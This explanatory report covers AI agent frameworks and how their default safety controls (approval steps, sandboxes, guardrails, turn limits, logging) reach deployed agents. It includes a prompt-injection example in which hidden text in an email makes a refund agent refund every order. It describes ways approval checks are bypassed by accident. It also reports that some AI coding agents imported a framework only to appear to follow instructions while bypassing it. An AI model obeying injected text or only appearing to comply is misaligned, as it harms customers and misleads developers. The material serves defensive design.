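# Agent frameworks and the uneven reach of AI safety controls

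## What an agent framework does and why its defaults matter

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools and acting on the results. The model on its own takes in text and produces text. A tool is ordinary software that the model can request by name, such as a web search, a database query or a bank transfer. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the vendor and the amount, submits the expense and checks the result. If the expense system flags a hotel bill as too high, the model has to work out the next step without a script. It might ask whether it may look up the company's expense policy, and then the loop continues.

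Developers can write that loop themselves or use an agent framework, a software library that supplies the loop, tool calling, memory and control flow. *ADK Arena* (2026), a project that compares agent frameworks, collected 51 for Python alone. Each framework has settings, some of which govern safety controls, the mechanisms that limit, check or record what an agent does. A control's default is its state when the developer sets nothing. If developers mostly leave defaults alone, the people who maintain a framework are in effect choosing controls for organizations they don't know. Two companies using the same model for the same task could get different protection because their programmers work in different languages. This empirical claim could fail at several points.

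### What a framework adds to a bare model

Without a framework, a developer works directly with the model's API (application programming interface), through which a program sends requests to a model and receives its replies. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything itself but outputs a structured request, which either the developer's code or the provider's servers carry out. The developer's program sends the user's message and a list of available tools. If the reply names a tool and its arguments, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. It repeats this until the model replies without asking for a tool, or stops for some other reason.

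That is a short piece of code, and Anthropic's *Building effective agents* recommends starting with it. According to Anthropic, frameworks simplify routine work but add layers that can hide the underlying prompts and responses, and wrong assumptions about those layers are a common source of error among its customers. A developer who follows this advice gets no framework defaults, good or bad, so the agent has only the controls the developer thinks to write.

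Most of a framework's value comes from the features around the loop. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes the runner in the company's framework, which calls the model, executes any tool calls, switches to another agent if the model hands the task over, and returns the final answer. The runner can also stop early if it reaches a limit on the number of turns, if a guardrail (an automatic check on what goes in or comes out) raises an error, or if a tool call needs a person's approval. Approval is more work to build than it sounds because the program has to save a half-finished run, wait for someone to answer, and then resume from the same state. A developer using the bare API may understandably put that off.

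How much of this the vendor runs is a matter of product choice. OpenAI offers three levels:

- With the Responses API, the developer calls the model directly and builds the rest.
- With the Agents SDK, the loop runs inside the developer's application, and the developer controls storage and approvals. (An SDK, or software development kit, is a vendor's or project's official library for one programming language.)
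- With the Agents API, OpenAI runs the agent, with an optional sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and processes code can reach.

Anthropic offers a similar range, but a team's options depend on its programming language. According to Anthropic's *Agent SDK overview*, the library with built-in permissions, sessions and hooks (places where a developer can insert custom checks) is available for Python and TypeScript. A team working in another language can launch Anthropic's command-line program from its own code. It can also use the plain client library and either write the loop itself or use a helper that is still in beta.

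Many writers call everything around the model the "harness". Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) counts the loop, the tools, the context management and the guardrails as part of it. A framework is a prewritten harness, or most of one.

### One tool call, from request to effect

Suppose an online shop builds an agent that answers customers' emails and can issue refunds. When a customer writes in about a broken lamp, the application gives the model the email, the shop's instructions and a description of a tool named `issue_refund`. The model replies with a request to call that tool with an order number and an amount, but no money has moved yet.

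The framework reads the request, finds the function it names and checks that the arguments have the right form. It may then pause until a person approves the call. If the refund function is part of the shop's own application, the framework calls it directly. Often the tool sits elsewhere, and the agent reaches it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes this process for a travel assistant. A client library turns the model's request into a protocol message and sends it to a server, which matches it to the right tool. The refund code then runs on some machine, with some set of credentials, and issues the refund. The result goes back to the model as text.

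Suppose the email also contains a line in white type telling the agent to refund every order the customer has placed. This is prompt injection, text from a user or an outside source that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions. Several layers along the path could stop it.

| Layer | A control that could stop the bad refunds | Who usually sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Training to disregard orders that appear inside an email | The model's developer |
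| Framework | An approval step before `issue_refund` runs | The framework's maintainers, through the default, then the application's developer |
| Tool protocol | A check that this client may request refunds at all | The protocol's designers, the writers of its libraries, the server's operator |
| Execution environment | A payment credential with a low spending limit | Whoever runs the machine |
| Gateway | A cap on refunds per hour across all the shop's agents | A central security or platform team |
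| The organization's own rules | A policy that staff sign off large refunds | Management |

A gateway is a service between agents and the models or tools they call, and it can apply one policy to many agents. Other sources divide agent systems differently. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) uses three layers (interface, core and runtime), while Anthropic uses four components (model, harness, tools and environment). Anthropic includes more than the model because, it argues, a well-trained model can still be attacked through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool.

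The protocol layer is weaker than its place in the table suggests. The MCP specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), requires users to explicitly approve any request by a server to use the client's model, but MCP "itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", so enforcement is left to the developers of the client and server software. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the next version, from July 2026, as moving critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators. Much of what the protocol requires therefore depends on the libraries that implement it, which also have their own defaults.

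### Absent, opt-in, opt-out and mandatory controls

Knowing that a product has a control is not enough, because default protections vary a good deal. The coding agent Aider has no sandbox, while OpenAI's Codex runs in a container cut off from the network. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and counted the controls they ship: 15 offered approval of individual actions, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted directories, and 14 let users write rules.

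A control can be absent, opt-in, opt-out, or mandatory. If it is absent, a developer who wants it must build or buy it. An opt-in control is off until the developer switches it on, an opt-out control is on until the developer switches it off, and a mandatory control is always on. Identity checks between agents are nearly absent. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) measured the defaults of four widely used frameworks against eight requirements for identity and authorization, including that an agent pass on narrower permissions when it delegates a task. Three frameworks met none of the requirements, and MCP's authorization scheme, which the paper counts as the fourth, met some.

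The clearest record of a control moving between opt-in, on by default and mandatory comes from outside AI. Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Microsoft published figures on its use in 2023. The control was at first opt-in for business customers, and only 0.7% of monthly active users had it in 2017. Microsoft made it free in 2018, and the share rose to 1.8% over the next year. In 2019 Microsoft turned it on by default for new customer organizations, and more than 80% of them left it on. From 2022 it did the same for existing organizations, often small ones that had never changed their security settings, and more than 94% kept it on. Microsoft had made the control mandatory for consumer accounts in 2013, and every consumer account older than 60 days has it.

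These are the company's internal numbers. The opt-in rates count users and the later rates count organizations, but the gap between them is too wide for that difference to explain. Overall use among business customers was still only a little over 37% in 2023, because the new default had not reached everyone.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of deployments in which a given control is in force. To calculate it, divide all deployments into groups, one for each framework and language plus one for agents with no framework, and add up:

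coverage = Σ (the group's share of deployments × the fraction of the group with the control on)

If a framework turns a safety control on by default, the fraction of its agents that have the control is one minus the opt-out rate; if the control is off by default, the fraction is the opt-in rate. For agents built without a framework, it is the proportion of developers who build the control themselves.

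The numbers in this example are invented. Framework A accounts for 20% of deployments and has a safety control on by default, which 5% of developers using it switch off. Framework B accounts for 30% and has the control off by default, and 15% of developers using it switch it on. The other 50% of deployments use no framework, and developers build the control in 10% of those.

| Group | Share | Fraction with control on | Adds to coverage | Adds if B's default is on |
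|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework A | 20% | 95% | 19.0 points | 19.0 points |
| Framework B | 30% | 15%, or 95% with the default on | 4.5 points | 28.5 points |
| No framework | 50% | 10% | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| Coverage | | | 28.5% | 52.5% |

Coverage nearly doubles when B's maintainers turn the safety control on by default, assuming B's developers opt out at the same 5% rate as A's. Changing defaults can't raise coverage any further, since the control is now on by default in both frameworks. Removing the option to turn it off would add another 2.5 percentage points. Any gain beyond that has to come from the half of deployments that use no framework.

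In general, switching a framework's default from off to on raises coverage by

the framework's share × (1 − opt-out rate − opt-in rate)

For B that is 0.30 × (1 − 0.05 − 0.15), or 24 points. Defaults decide which controls reach deployed agents only if three things are true, and the first two can be seen in this expression. First, many deployments use frameworks. If only 10% did, coverage in the example would be 18.5% even if all of those frameworks had the control on by default. Second, developers seldom change defaults in either direction. If half of them would switch the control on unprompted, the default would matter much less. Third, frameworks' defaults differ. If every framework left the control off, coverage would be poor but even, and no organization could blame its choice of vendor.

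Coverage is a crude measure because it counts a hobby project the same as a bank's refund agent, and a weak control that is turned on the same as a strong one. It also does not show whether a framework's defaults caused its coverage. Cautious developers may choose the framework with the stricter defaults, in which case some of A's 95% would have had the control anyway.

### Do people leave defaults alone?

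Microsoft's figures suggest that they do. With an opt-out rate of 20% and an opt-in rate of 1.8%, switching B's default on would gain about 23 points. Rajiv Shah and Christian Sandvig found a smaller gap in a 2005 study of home Wi-Fi routers, according to an abstract reproduced on a cryptography mailing list by ianG (2013) in *RSA recommends against use of its own products*. When a manufacturer set a default, 96 to 99% of users kept it. When experts only urged users to change a setting, 28 to 57% did. At those rates, the switch would gain between 12 and 21 points, which is still a lot, though a fair share of users followed the advice without a change in the default.

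Evidence from agents themselves supports the thesis less well. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long prompted users to approve commands as it worked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with approvals bypassed, and that 62% of users had ever used the bypass or turned off approval prompts for shell commands. In an Anthropic study covered by The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let about 20% of sessions run with full automatic approval, and users granted more autonomy as they gained experience. B's new default would gain 18 points if 25% of its developers opted out, but only 7 if 62% did.

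The difference is probably that approval prompts annoy people more. A second login factor interrupts people now and then, whereas Wang and colleagues note that a single request to restructure some code can set off dozens of approval prompts. A log or spending limit that nobody notices may well stay on where an approval step would be turned off. Claude Code's users also see the prompts all day, while a developer who builds on a framework sets the control once, for other people, and may never look at it again. None of these figures directly measures what those developers do.

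Approval steps can also be in place without giving much protection. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt had been replaced with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of them refused it. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the low human refusal rate matters even if one doubts the result for auto mode.

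In August 2026 the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans. For the time being, it kept the mode opt-in for Enterprise customers and for those who use Claude Code through the API or a cloud provider. Administrators could override these defaults by setting one for their whole organization, as Garner Health did for all 550 of its employees.

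## How many deployments use a framework, and which ones

A framework's default can protect only the agents built on it. Two measurements from 2026 give very different impressions of how many agents that is. *ADK Arena* counted downloads of 51 Python frameworks in April and found 233 million a month for LangChain, the most popular. *State of AI Engineering*, by the software-monitoring company Datadog, found that almost 18% of organizations used agent frameworks at the start of the year, up from just over 9% a year earlier.

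The download counts and the 18% figure can both be right. Downloads roughly indicate each framework's share of the market, while the 18% is the share of organizations that use any framework. LangChain could dominate among framework users even if most organizations used no framework. Both measurements also have faults, some of which change the answer considerably.

### What the download counts include

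According to *ADK Arena*, the top five frameworks account for more than 93% of downloads, although the figures it lists add up to about 91.5%. LangChain has more downloads than the next four combined, and only 14 frameworks exceed a million a month. LangChain also has about 280,000 dependent repositories, which are public GitHub projects that list it as software they need, while the median framework has fewer than 200.

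Download counts, however, don't measure how many people use a package. PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to claude-agent-sdk* notes that its counts may include automated builds and mirrors, which are servers that copy the whole package index. Many teams have a server that reinstalls every package their code uses whenever someone changes the code. If it does this 50 times a day (an invented figure), one team generates 1,500 downloads a month, and about 155,000 such teams would account for all of LangChain's. Counts can also change sharply for no visible reason. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents, recorded 130.5 million downloads of OpenAI's Codex in its peak week and 4 million in the latest week of data, which was in October 2026.

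Installing one framework can also install another. Fourteen of the frameworks in *ADK Arena* depend on LangChain in some way. LangGraph, from the same company, requires LangChain's core package, and LangChain's code imports LangGraph, so one project can add to both counts.

The second-largest entry in *ADK Arena*, listed as an Anthropic agent SDK, is probably Anthropic's plain client library, which is not an agent framework. *ADK Arena* gives the entry 103.8 million downloads a month and 3,300 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users). PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists the agent SDK and the client library separately, and the client library's figures are much closer to those. It had 35.3 million weekly downloads and 3,606 stars in June, according to What's Trending in AI's *Anthropic Python SDK*. The agent SDK had about 3.3 million weekly downloads in May, according to DepScope's *claude-agent-sdk*,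 and 6,935 stars, according to Ecosyste.ms.

More than a fifth of the original download total came from a library that many developers use without any framework. Replacing it with the real agent SDK, which has roughly 14 million downloads a month, moves that entry down to fifth and leaves the top five with about 90% of the total, so the market is still very concentrated.

### Which frameworks developers say they use

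Surveys avoid the problem of automated downloads and produce different rankings. *Agents on a leash*, from the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, reports a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April 2026.

| Framework | Python downloads per month (*ADK Arena*) | Respondents who had used it (Stack Overflow) |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 233.1 million | 26% |
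| LangGraph | 44.9 million | 19% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 24.2 million | 27% |
| Pydantic AI | 23.4 million | 3% |
| CrewAI | 6.7 million | 12% |
| Google ADK | 6.4 million | 11% |
| Strands Agents | 5.1 million | 4% |
| Semantic Kernel | 2.7 million | 10% |

Pydantic AI has almost as many downloads as OpenAI's SDK but a ninth as many users in the survey. Microsoft's Semantic Kernel has few Python downloads but a fair number of users, perhaps because it also has a .NET version that the Python index doesn't cover.

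The survey percentages in the table come from a chart, but the article's text gives lower figures of 22% for LangChain and 14% for OpenAI's SDK. The survey also lists OpenClaw as a framework, although the same article calls it an assistant, so the survey evidently did not clearly separate building an agent from using one.

OpenAI's share is even higher in Temporal's *The State of Development Report 2026* (2026). Temporal, which sells software for orchestrating agents, commissioned a survey of people in the US and UK who already use agents, and kept 554 responses. Among teams it classes as successful, apparently by their own rating, 51.1% were building on OpenAI's Agents SDK, against 30.2% of the rest. The overall figure is about 48%, because most respondents thought their company was doing better than its peers and so counted as successful. In a separate question about AI tools, only 7.3%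 of the successful teams and 2.3% of the others used LangChain or LangGraph. The LangChain figure seems implausibly low, and the Agents SDK figure implausibly high. Some respondents who reported using the SDK may have meant OpenAI's API in general.

LangChain's influence may extend beyond its direct users. In *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Cisco, followed 15 framework repositories from late 2022 to March 2026. They found 590 people who had contributed code to frameworks from more than one organization, and 82.5% of them had contributed to LangChain. CrewAI's developers originally built it on LangChain's core, and Langflow, a visual tool for building agents, uses LangChain components directly. A change to a LangChain default could therefore spread to agents built on another framework, provided that framework uses the affected component.

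The same study gives a good reason to ignore GitHub stars. AutoGPT, an early autonomous agent, gained 111,967 stars in a single month in 2023, but it has only 9.4 code contributors per thousand stars, compared with 41.2 for LangChain. Zhang and colleagues had no data on downloads or deployments, so their work shows which projects attract programmers but not how many agents run on them.

LangChain and OpenAI's SDK are probably the two biggest frameworks for building agents in Python, but the evidence doesn't settle which is bigger.

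### What the 18% is a percentage of

Datadog's data has an advantage over download counts and surveys because it comes from software that Datadog's customers run. Datadog checks the package dependencies of each monitored service for any of 35 frameworks. Adoption grew similarly at start-ups, mid-sized companies and large enterprises.

Datadog doesn't give the denominator for this finding. For some other findings, it divides by the number of organizations that send it data on their language model calls. If it did the same here, more than four in five organizations that run AI applications used none of the 35 frameworks. But it might have divided by all the organizations whose services it monitors, many of which may have no agents. If only 40% of those organizations built AI applications, for example, 45% of the ones that did would have used a framework.

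The list of frameworks is also incomplete. It includes OpenAI's SDK, LangChain, Vercel's AI SDK and Spring AI, but not Google ADK, the Claude Agent SDK or Microsoft's Agent Framework, so the true figure is likely higher. But an organization counts as a user if even one of its services contains a framework. The share of organizations that use a framework can therefore be much larger than the share of agents that do, and coverage depends on the share of agents.

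Datadog acknowledges that its customers are unusual in that they tend to take software infrastructure seriously and use cloud services more than most companies. They may be more willing to adopt frameworks, or they may have the engineers to manage without them.

### Agents built without a framework

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 development teams in depth. The project ran from April to November 2025 and focused on agents with real users. It was led from the University of California, Berkeley, with gifts from companies including Google, IBM and Amazon. Seventeen of the teams had built their agents in-house with direct calls to a model's API, two used LangChain or LangGraph, and one used DSPy, a framework best known for optimizing prompts.

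In their survey, by contrast, 61% of deployed agents used a framework, with LangChain and LangGraph together at 25% and CrewAI at 11%. Only 29 people answered that question, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for the gap between the survey and the interviews. The standard 95% intervals do not overlap, running from about 5 to 36% for the interviews and from about 42 to 76% for the survey.

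The difference probably comes from who took part. The interviews began with teams the researchers knew at major technology companies, then expanded to others. The survey recruited people at agent conferences, on professional networks and in an online course about agents, where framework users are likely to be more common. Neither group is a random sample, and Pan and colleagues say their results should not be treated as fixed estimates of prevalence.

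Some of the interviewed teams wrote their own code because they needed to connect their agents to in-house systems in ways that frameworks made difficult. Others found the basic loop easy enough to write and didn't want the extra dependencies. In some companies, security policy prohibited certain outside libraries, so more secure framework defaults would not reach some of the most cautious organizations.

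Two more teams started with a framework such as CrewAI but replaced it with their own code before going into production. If this is common, many products will lack the framework safety controls their prototypes had, unless someone rebuilds them.

Agents built without a framework can still be protected. Six of the interviewed teams restricted their agents to reading data, and three ran them in sandboxes or simulated environments. These protections are fairly strong and didn't depend on a framework's defaults. However, the researchers found that teams put quality and correctness ahead of security.

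Public code offers another estimate, though an unreliable one. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study by university researchers, covers 1,575 agent projects collected from GitHub up to July 2025. The ten leading frameworks appeared 199 times, so at most 13% of the projects used any of them. Yet the study also found that 96% of the most-starred quarter of projects combined two or more frameworks, which would mean about 380 projects and at least 750 uses of a framework. These findings can both be true only if the researchers counted a much wider range of software as frameworks for the second one. Public repositories also include many experiments that nobody deployed.

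### Ready-made agents

Many organizations don't build their own agents. For *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, Anthropic and the research firm Material surveyed over 500 technical leaders in the United States in late 2025. Of these, 21% said their organizations relied entirely on ready-made agents, 20% built their own, and 47% combined the two. Anthropic sells both agents and the means to build them, so it had no obvious reason to favor either answer.

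The vendor of a ready-made agent chooses its defaults. If the vendor used a framework, the framework's defaults could reach the customer indirectly. But one company that Pan and colleagues interviewed, which deploys agents for many clients, had written its own orchestration layer because the clients' systems varied so much.

Coding agents are a large part of this group. In the Stack Overflow survey, 59% of respondents used agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier. The most common tools were GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. About 69% used a single agent rather than several specialized or coordinated ones, and 60% blocked agents from changing a system without approval.

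That 60% is a share of respondents, not of deployments, so it doesn't show how many deployments an approval step would cover. Most of those respondents supervise a ready-made tool on their own computers. An agent that answers a company's customers has no such person supervising it unless its developers arrange for one.

Logging is a better-documented control. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a public survey with 1,340 responses in late 2025, found that 57% of respondents had agents in production, and that 71.5% of those could trace an agent's individual steps and tool calls. LangChain sells a tracing product, and its followers are presumably over-represented. If the tracing figure is roughly right, though, a control that helps developers fix their own bugs can reach most deployments. The survey doesn't give separate figures for agents built with and without a framework, so it can't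 show how much of this tracing is due to framework defaults.

Companies may be shifting from buying software to building it. In Temporal's survey, 92% of respondents had tried to build software that they would previously have bought, and about a quarter said they had succeeded and that it had made a big difference. As more companies build their own agents, more will have to decide whether to use a framework or leave that decision to an AI.

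### TypeScript, Java, .NET and Go

If protection depends on programming language, Python figures alone won't do. For TypeScript there are at least download counts from npm, the package index for JavaScript and TypeScript. AgentScout's *NPM AI Packages Weekly Download Tracker* (2026) has these for one week in April:

| Package | What it is | Weekly downloads |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI client | Plain API client | 18.0 million |
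| Anthropic client | Plain API client | 14.8 million |
| Vercel AI SDK | Framework | 11.4 million |
| Claude Agent SDK | Framework | 4.2 million |

Mastra, a newer TypeScript framework, had 795,000 in a slightly later count by AgentScout (2026).

The two plain clients together have about twice as many downloads as the two large frameworks, which suggests that plenty of developers work directly with the API in TypeScript as well. The downloads don't show what share of TypeScript agents lack a framework, because many programs that call a model are not agents, and a framework may install a plain client for its own use, as 24 of the 51 Python frameworks in *ADK Arena* do with OpenAI's client.

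The TypeScript market also differs from the Python one. Vercel's SDK is far ahead of the other TypeScript frameworks in the table but does not appear in the Python rankings. The Claude Agent SDK had more weekly downloads in TypeScript than in Python, though the two counts come from different months, April and May. A team that moves from Python to TypeScript is therefore likely to rely on different maintainers, who set their own defaults.

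Comparable numbers for Java, .NET and Go are hard to find. Datadog includes Semantic Kernel and the Java framework Spring AI, but does not separate its results by language. The 10% of Stack Overflow respondents who had used Semantic Kernel might have done so in .NET, Python or Java. This gap is serious because large companies run a lot of their internal software on Java and .NET. Without these numbers, nobody can say how many agents would benefit if a Java framework switched on a control that its Python equivalent already had.

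### When an AI writes the agent

In Anthropic's survey, 86% of organizations used AI coding agents for production code. So AI will write a growing share of agents, and it may not use a framework as its maintainers intended.

*ADK Arena* tested this. Two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Opus 4.6, had to write a program for each of the 51 frameworks and four sets of test tasks, which makes 408 programs. The researchers ran the exercise several times with different reference material. They then counted the programs that both passed validation and made genuine use of the framework's own functions:

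- 28% with only the documentation
- 33% with no reference material
- 40% with only the framework's source code

The other 60 to 72% of cases include both programs in which the AI bypassed the framework and programs that crashed or never worked, and the published results don't separate the two. Each attempt was limited to five minutes, and newer models would probably fail less often. With both documentation and source code, 57% of programs passed validation, but that figure includes any with only a thin wrapper around the framework.

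Even so, bypassing the framework was common enough that the researchers had to design checks against it. Some programs imported the framework to appear to follow the instructions, but then sent ordinary web requests to the model. In such a program, an approval step that is on by default never runs, because the tool calls don't go through the framework. A survey of package lists, such as Datadog's, would still count the program as a framework user.

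The low score for documentation is surprising. *ADK Arena* reports that the AI tended to copy the short introductory examples with few changes, and so produced a thin wrapper. If that is right, the examples in a framework's documentation work rather like a second set of defaults. If maintainers add an optional safety control but leave it out of the first example, many AI-written agents will probably lack it.

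AIs that write code may also concentrate the market further. Without reference material, they did better with popular frameworks. The frameworks that still worked had a median download rank of 22, compared with 34 for those that failed. An AI choosing a framework might well pick one it already knows. The largest projects' defaults would then apply to more programs, at least among those that use the framework properly.

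### How many agents defaults could reach

A reasonable estimate is that 15 to 60% of the agents organizations build themselves use a framework. The low end comes from the interviews by Pan and colleagues, and the high end from their survey. Datadog's 18% is near the bottom of this range if it is a share of organizations with AI applications. If it is a share of all customers, the share among those with AI applications would be higher and could be well inside the range.

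Framework adoption among Datadog's customers doubled in a year, and the interviews and the survey are now more than a year old, which favors the upper half of the range. But some teams drop their framework before production, and some AI-written programs appear to use one but don't, which favors the lower half. Roughly a third is a fair guess, with low confidence.

The proportion is smaller if we include ready-made agents. If organizations in Anthropic's survey that both buy and build agents buy half and build half, and we exclude those that gave another answer, about half of all agents would be custom-built. Framework defaults would then directly reach between 7 and 30% of all agents. The share would be higher if vendors also use frameworks for the agents they sell.

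A single project could still make a noticeable difference. LangChain and LangGraph accounted for 10% of the agents in the interviews and 25% of those in the survey. If both frameworks turned on a control by default, its coverage among custom-built agents would rise by 8 to 20 percentage points, assuming the invented opt-in and opt-out rates from the earlier example.

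## What the main frameworks switch on by default

LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK both leave the approval step for tool calls off by default. LangChain is popular enough that changing this default could protect many agents. The Claude Agent SDK instead blocks any tool call that needs approval until a person or a rule approves it. For this control, an organization's protection depends on its choice of vendor until a developer changes the settings.

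The settings change often. OpenAI (2026) published 80 releases of its Python SDK between the start of the year and November 24, when the SDK reached version 0.26.0. Anthropic describes its SDK's permissions as of version 2.1.302 of Claude Code, which the SDK runs internally.

### A tool that deletes customer records

Suppose a developer copies a framework's introductory code and replaces the sample tool with one that deletes a customer's record. A customer then writes in about a late parcel, and the model generates a tool call to delete that customer's record, either through its own error or because of a prompt injection.

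The sample tool in OpenAI's *Quickstart* returns a fact about sharks. The developer turns an ordinary Python function into a tool by writing `@function_tool` above it, and nothing in the code concerns approval. If a tool set up this way deletes records, the framework runs it when the model calls it and passes the result back to the model, so the record is deleted before anyone sees a reply.

Changing that line to `@function_tool(needs_approval=True)` prevents this by pausing the run and returning a list of pending calls. But it also blocks legitimate deletions until the program handles the list. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* shows how to do that with six more lines of Python, in an example about canceling an order.

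Anyone who copies those six lines should read them first. They print "Approval required" and then approve the call without asking anybody. This is presumably a placeholder, but *ADK Arena* found that AI coding agents tend to copy introductory examples with few changes, so some deployed agents may well have an approval step that approves everything. OpenAI gave a better example when it introduced the feature. That one puts the question to a person and can reject the call, but it takes 18 lines and leaves out the function that asks the question. A minimal version for someone sitting at a terminal needs eight:

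```python
while result.interruptions:
    state = result.to_state()
    for call in result.interruptions:
        if input(f"Allow {call.name} {call.arguments}? (y/n) ") == "y":
            state.approve(call)
        else:
            state.reject(call)
    result = await Runner.run(agent, state)
```

Nobody sits at a terminal watching a real customer service agent, so the developer also has to store the paused run, notify a staff member and build a page where they can answer.

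LangChain's version of the agent would also delete the record. To add an approval step, the developer uses middleware, which is code the framework runs between the steps of the loop. The website Remote OpenClaw reproduces LangChain's example for a tool that sends emails. The approval step takes ten lines, or four if written compactly: two imports, the middleware with the name of the tool to pause, and a checkpointer, which saves the paused run. The program also needs code to collect the decision and resume the run. The example keeps paused runs in memory, which LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* recommends only for testing. For production, LangChain recommends a database.

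With the Claude Agent SDK in its default mode, Claude Code denies the call to delete the record because nobody has approved it. This also blocks deletions that customers have a good reason to request. The developer can fix this with a callback, a function that Claude Code calls when a request needs a decision. A simple one that asks a person takes about six lines. The developer can instead add the tool's name to the `allowed_tools` setting, which takes one line but lets every deletion go ahead without asking anyone.

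A developer in a hurry will be tempted by the one-line fix. Even so, a developer who never thinks about approval gets an agent that can't delete anything with this framework, but one that can delete every customer record with LangChain or OpenAI's SDK.

### The five controls

Microsoft's Agent Framework, the successor to Semantic Kernel and AutoGen, also leaves approval to the developer. A run that needs approval ends with a request instead of an answer, and the calling program must get the decision and start a new run. LangChain's *The best AI agent frameworks in 2026* (2026), a competitor's comparison, describes Microsoft's other controls.

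| Control | Framework | Default | Main gap or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval step | OpenAI Agents SDK | Opt-in for each tool | Misses tools the developer hasn't marked |
| | LangChain | Opt-in, from a list of tool names | Misses tools that aren't on the list |
| | Microsoft Agent Framework | Opt-in, for function tools | The program must check for requests after every run |
| | Claude Agent SDK | On | Misses pre-approved tools, read-only shell commands and file reads in the working directory |
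| Sandboxed code execution | OpenAI Agents SDK | Opt-in, as a separate type of agent | The local version is unsuitable for untrusted code |
| | Claude Agent SDK | Opt-in | Misses file tools, MCP servers and hooks; unavailable on native Windows |
| Input and output checks | OpenAI Agents SDK | Opt-in | Tool checks miss OpenAI's hosted tools, built-in local tools and hand-offs |
| | Microsoft Agent Framework | Opt-in, through Azure AI Foundry | The agent must be deployed through that service |
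| | Claude Agent SDK | Web search results summarized; custom checks opt-in | The developer must write the custom checks |
| Step limit | OpenAI Agents SDK | On, at 10 turns | A task that needs more turns stops unfinished |
| | Claude Agent SDK | Opt-in | The agent runs until it finishes |
| Logging | OpenAI Agents SDK | On | Unavailable to organizations with zero data retention |
| | Claude Agent SDK | On, as session files | The files are on the machine that runs the agent |
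| | LangChain | Opt-in, through LangSmith | LangSmith is a separate product |
| | Microsoft Agent Framework | Opt-in, through a setup function | The developer must choose where to send the logs |

According to LangChain's comparison, Google ADK includes session management and a browser-based debugging interface. These help developers inspect an agent but don't restrict what it does. The pattern in the table may not hold for Vercel's AI SDK, which accounts for a large part of the TypeScript market.

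By default, an agent built with OpenAI's framework acts without permission but stops after a fixed number of turns, while one built with Anthropic's needs permission for risky actions but can keep going indefinitely. The controls OpenAI switches on are mostly ones developers want anyway, since logs help them find bugs and a turn limit saves them money.

The products also differ in which tools an agent starts with. The Claude Agent SDK comes with tools that run shell commands and edit files, so letting the model use them freely would be reckless. An ordinary OpenAI agent has no tools until the developer adds some, and OpenAI might reasonably assume that a developer who adds a tool wants the agent to use it. This explains some of the difference in defaults, but not in the delete-record example, where the developer writes the dangerous tool in both cases.

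### Calls that get past an approval step

To decide whether to allow a tool call, Claude Code first runs any hooks. It then checks, in order, the rules that deny calls, the rules that require asking first, the permission mode, and the rules that allow calls. It uses the developer's callback only if none of these steps settles it.

This order makes it easy to disable a control by accident. Suppose a developer writes a callback that refuses to delete customers with unpaid invoices. The agent can use tools that aren't in `allowed_tools`, subject to approval, but the developer assumes it can't and lists the deletion tool there. Listing the tool approves it in advance, so the callback never runs and the agent can delete customers who owe money. Anthropic warns about this and recommends putting such checks in a hook, which runs first and on every call.

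Some rules also block less than their names suggest. A rule against editing a folder of secrets stops Claude's own file tools and simple shell redirections, but a script that Claude runs can still write to the files. If the developer uses `Write` instead of `Edit` in the rule, the rule has no effect.

A few protections stay on in every mode. For example, Claude Code never automatically approves a command that it recognizes would delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory. On Linux and macOS, it also won't start with approvals bypassed if it has administrator rights and isn't in a recognized sandbox. These controls are close to mandatory, but they protect the computer and would not protect the customer database.

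LangChain's approval step can let a call run after a person has rejected it. A developer can attach a condition so that only some calls pause for approval, and LangChain evaluates the condition again when the run resumes. Suppose a shop requires approval for deletions only outside office hours, which start at nine. The agent asks to delete a customer's record at 8:50, and a manager rejects the request at 9:05. The condition is now false, so LangChain deletes the record despite the rejection. LangChain documents this behavior and tells developers to write conditions that always give the same result for the same call.

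Reviewers can also make mistakes. LangChain lets them answer a request with their own message, an option meant for tools that ask a person a question. If a reviewer uses it to stop a customer's record from being deleted, writing "don't delete her", the tool doesn't run, but LangChain passes the message to the model as a successful result. The model could then tell the customer that her record is gone. The correct way to refuse is a separate "reject" decision.

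OpenAI's approvals are more robust in one respect, because they still apply when one agent hands the task to another or uses another as a tool. If a shop's general agent passed account questions to a specialist agent, the specialist's deletions would still pause for approval. In the Claude Agent SDK, bypassing approvals for the main agent also bypasses them for the agents it delegates to, even though Anthropic notes that those agents may have different instructions and behave less predictably.

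### Input checks that finish too late

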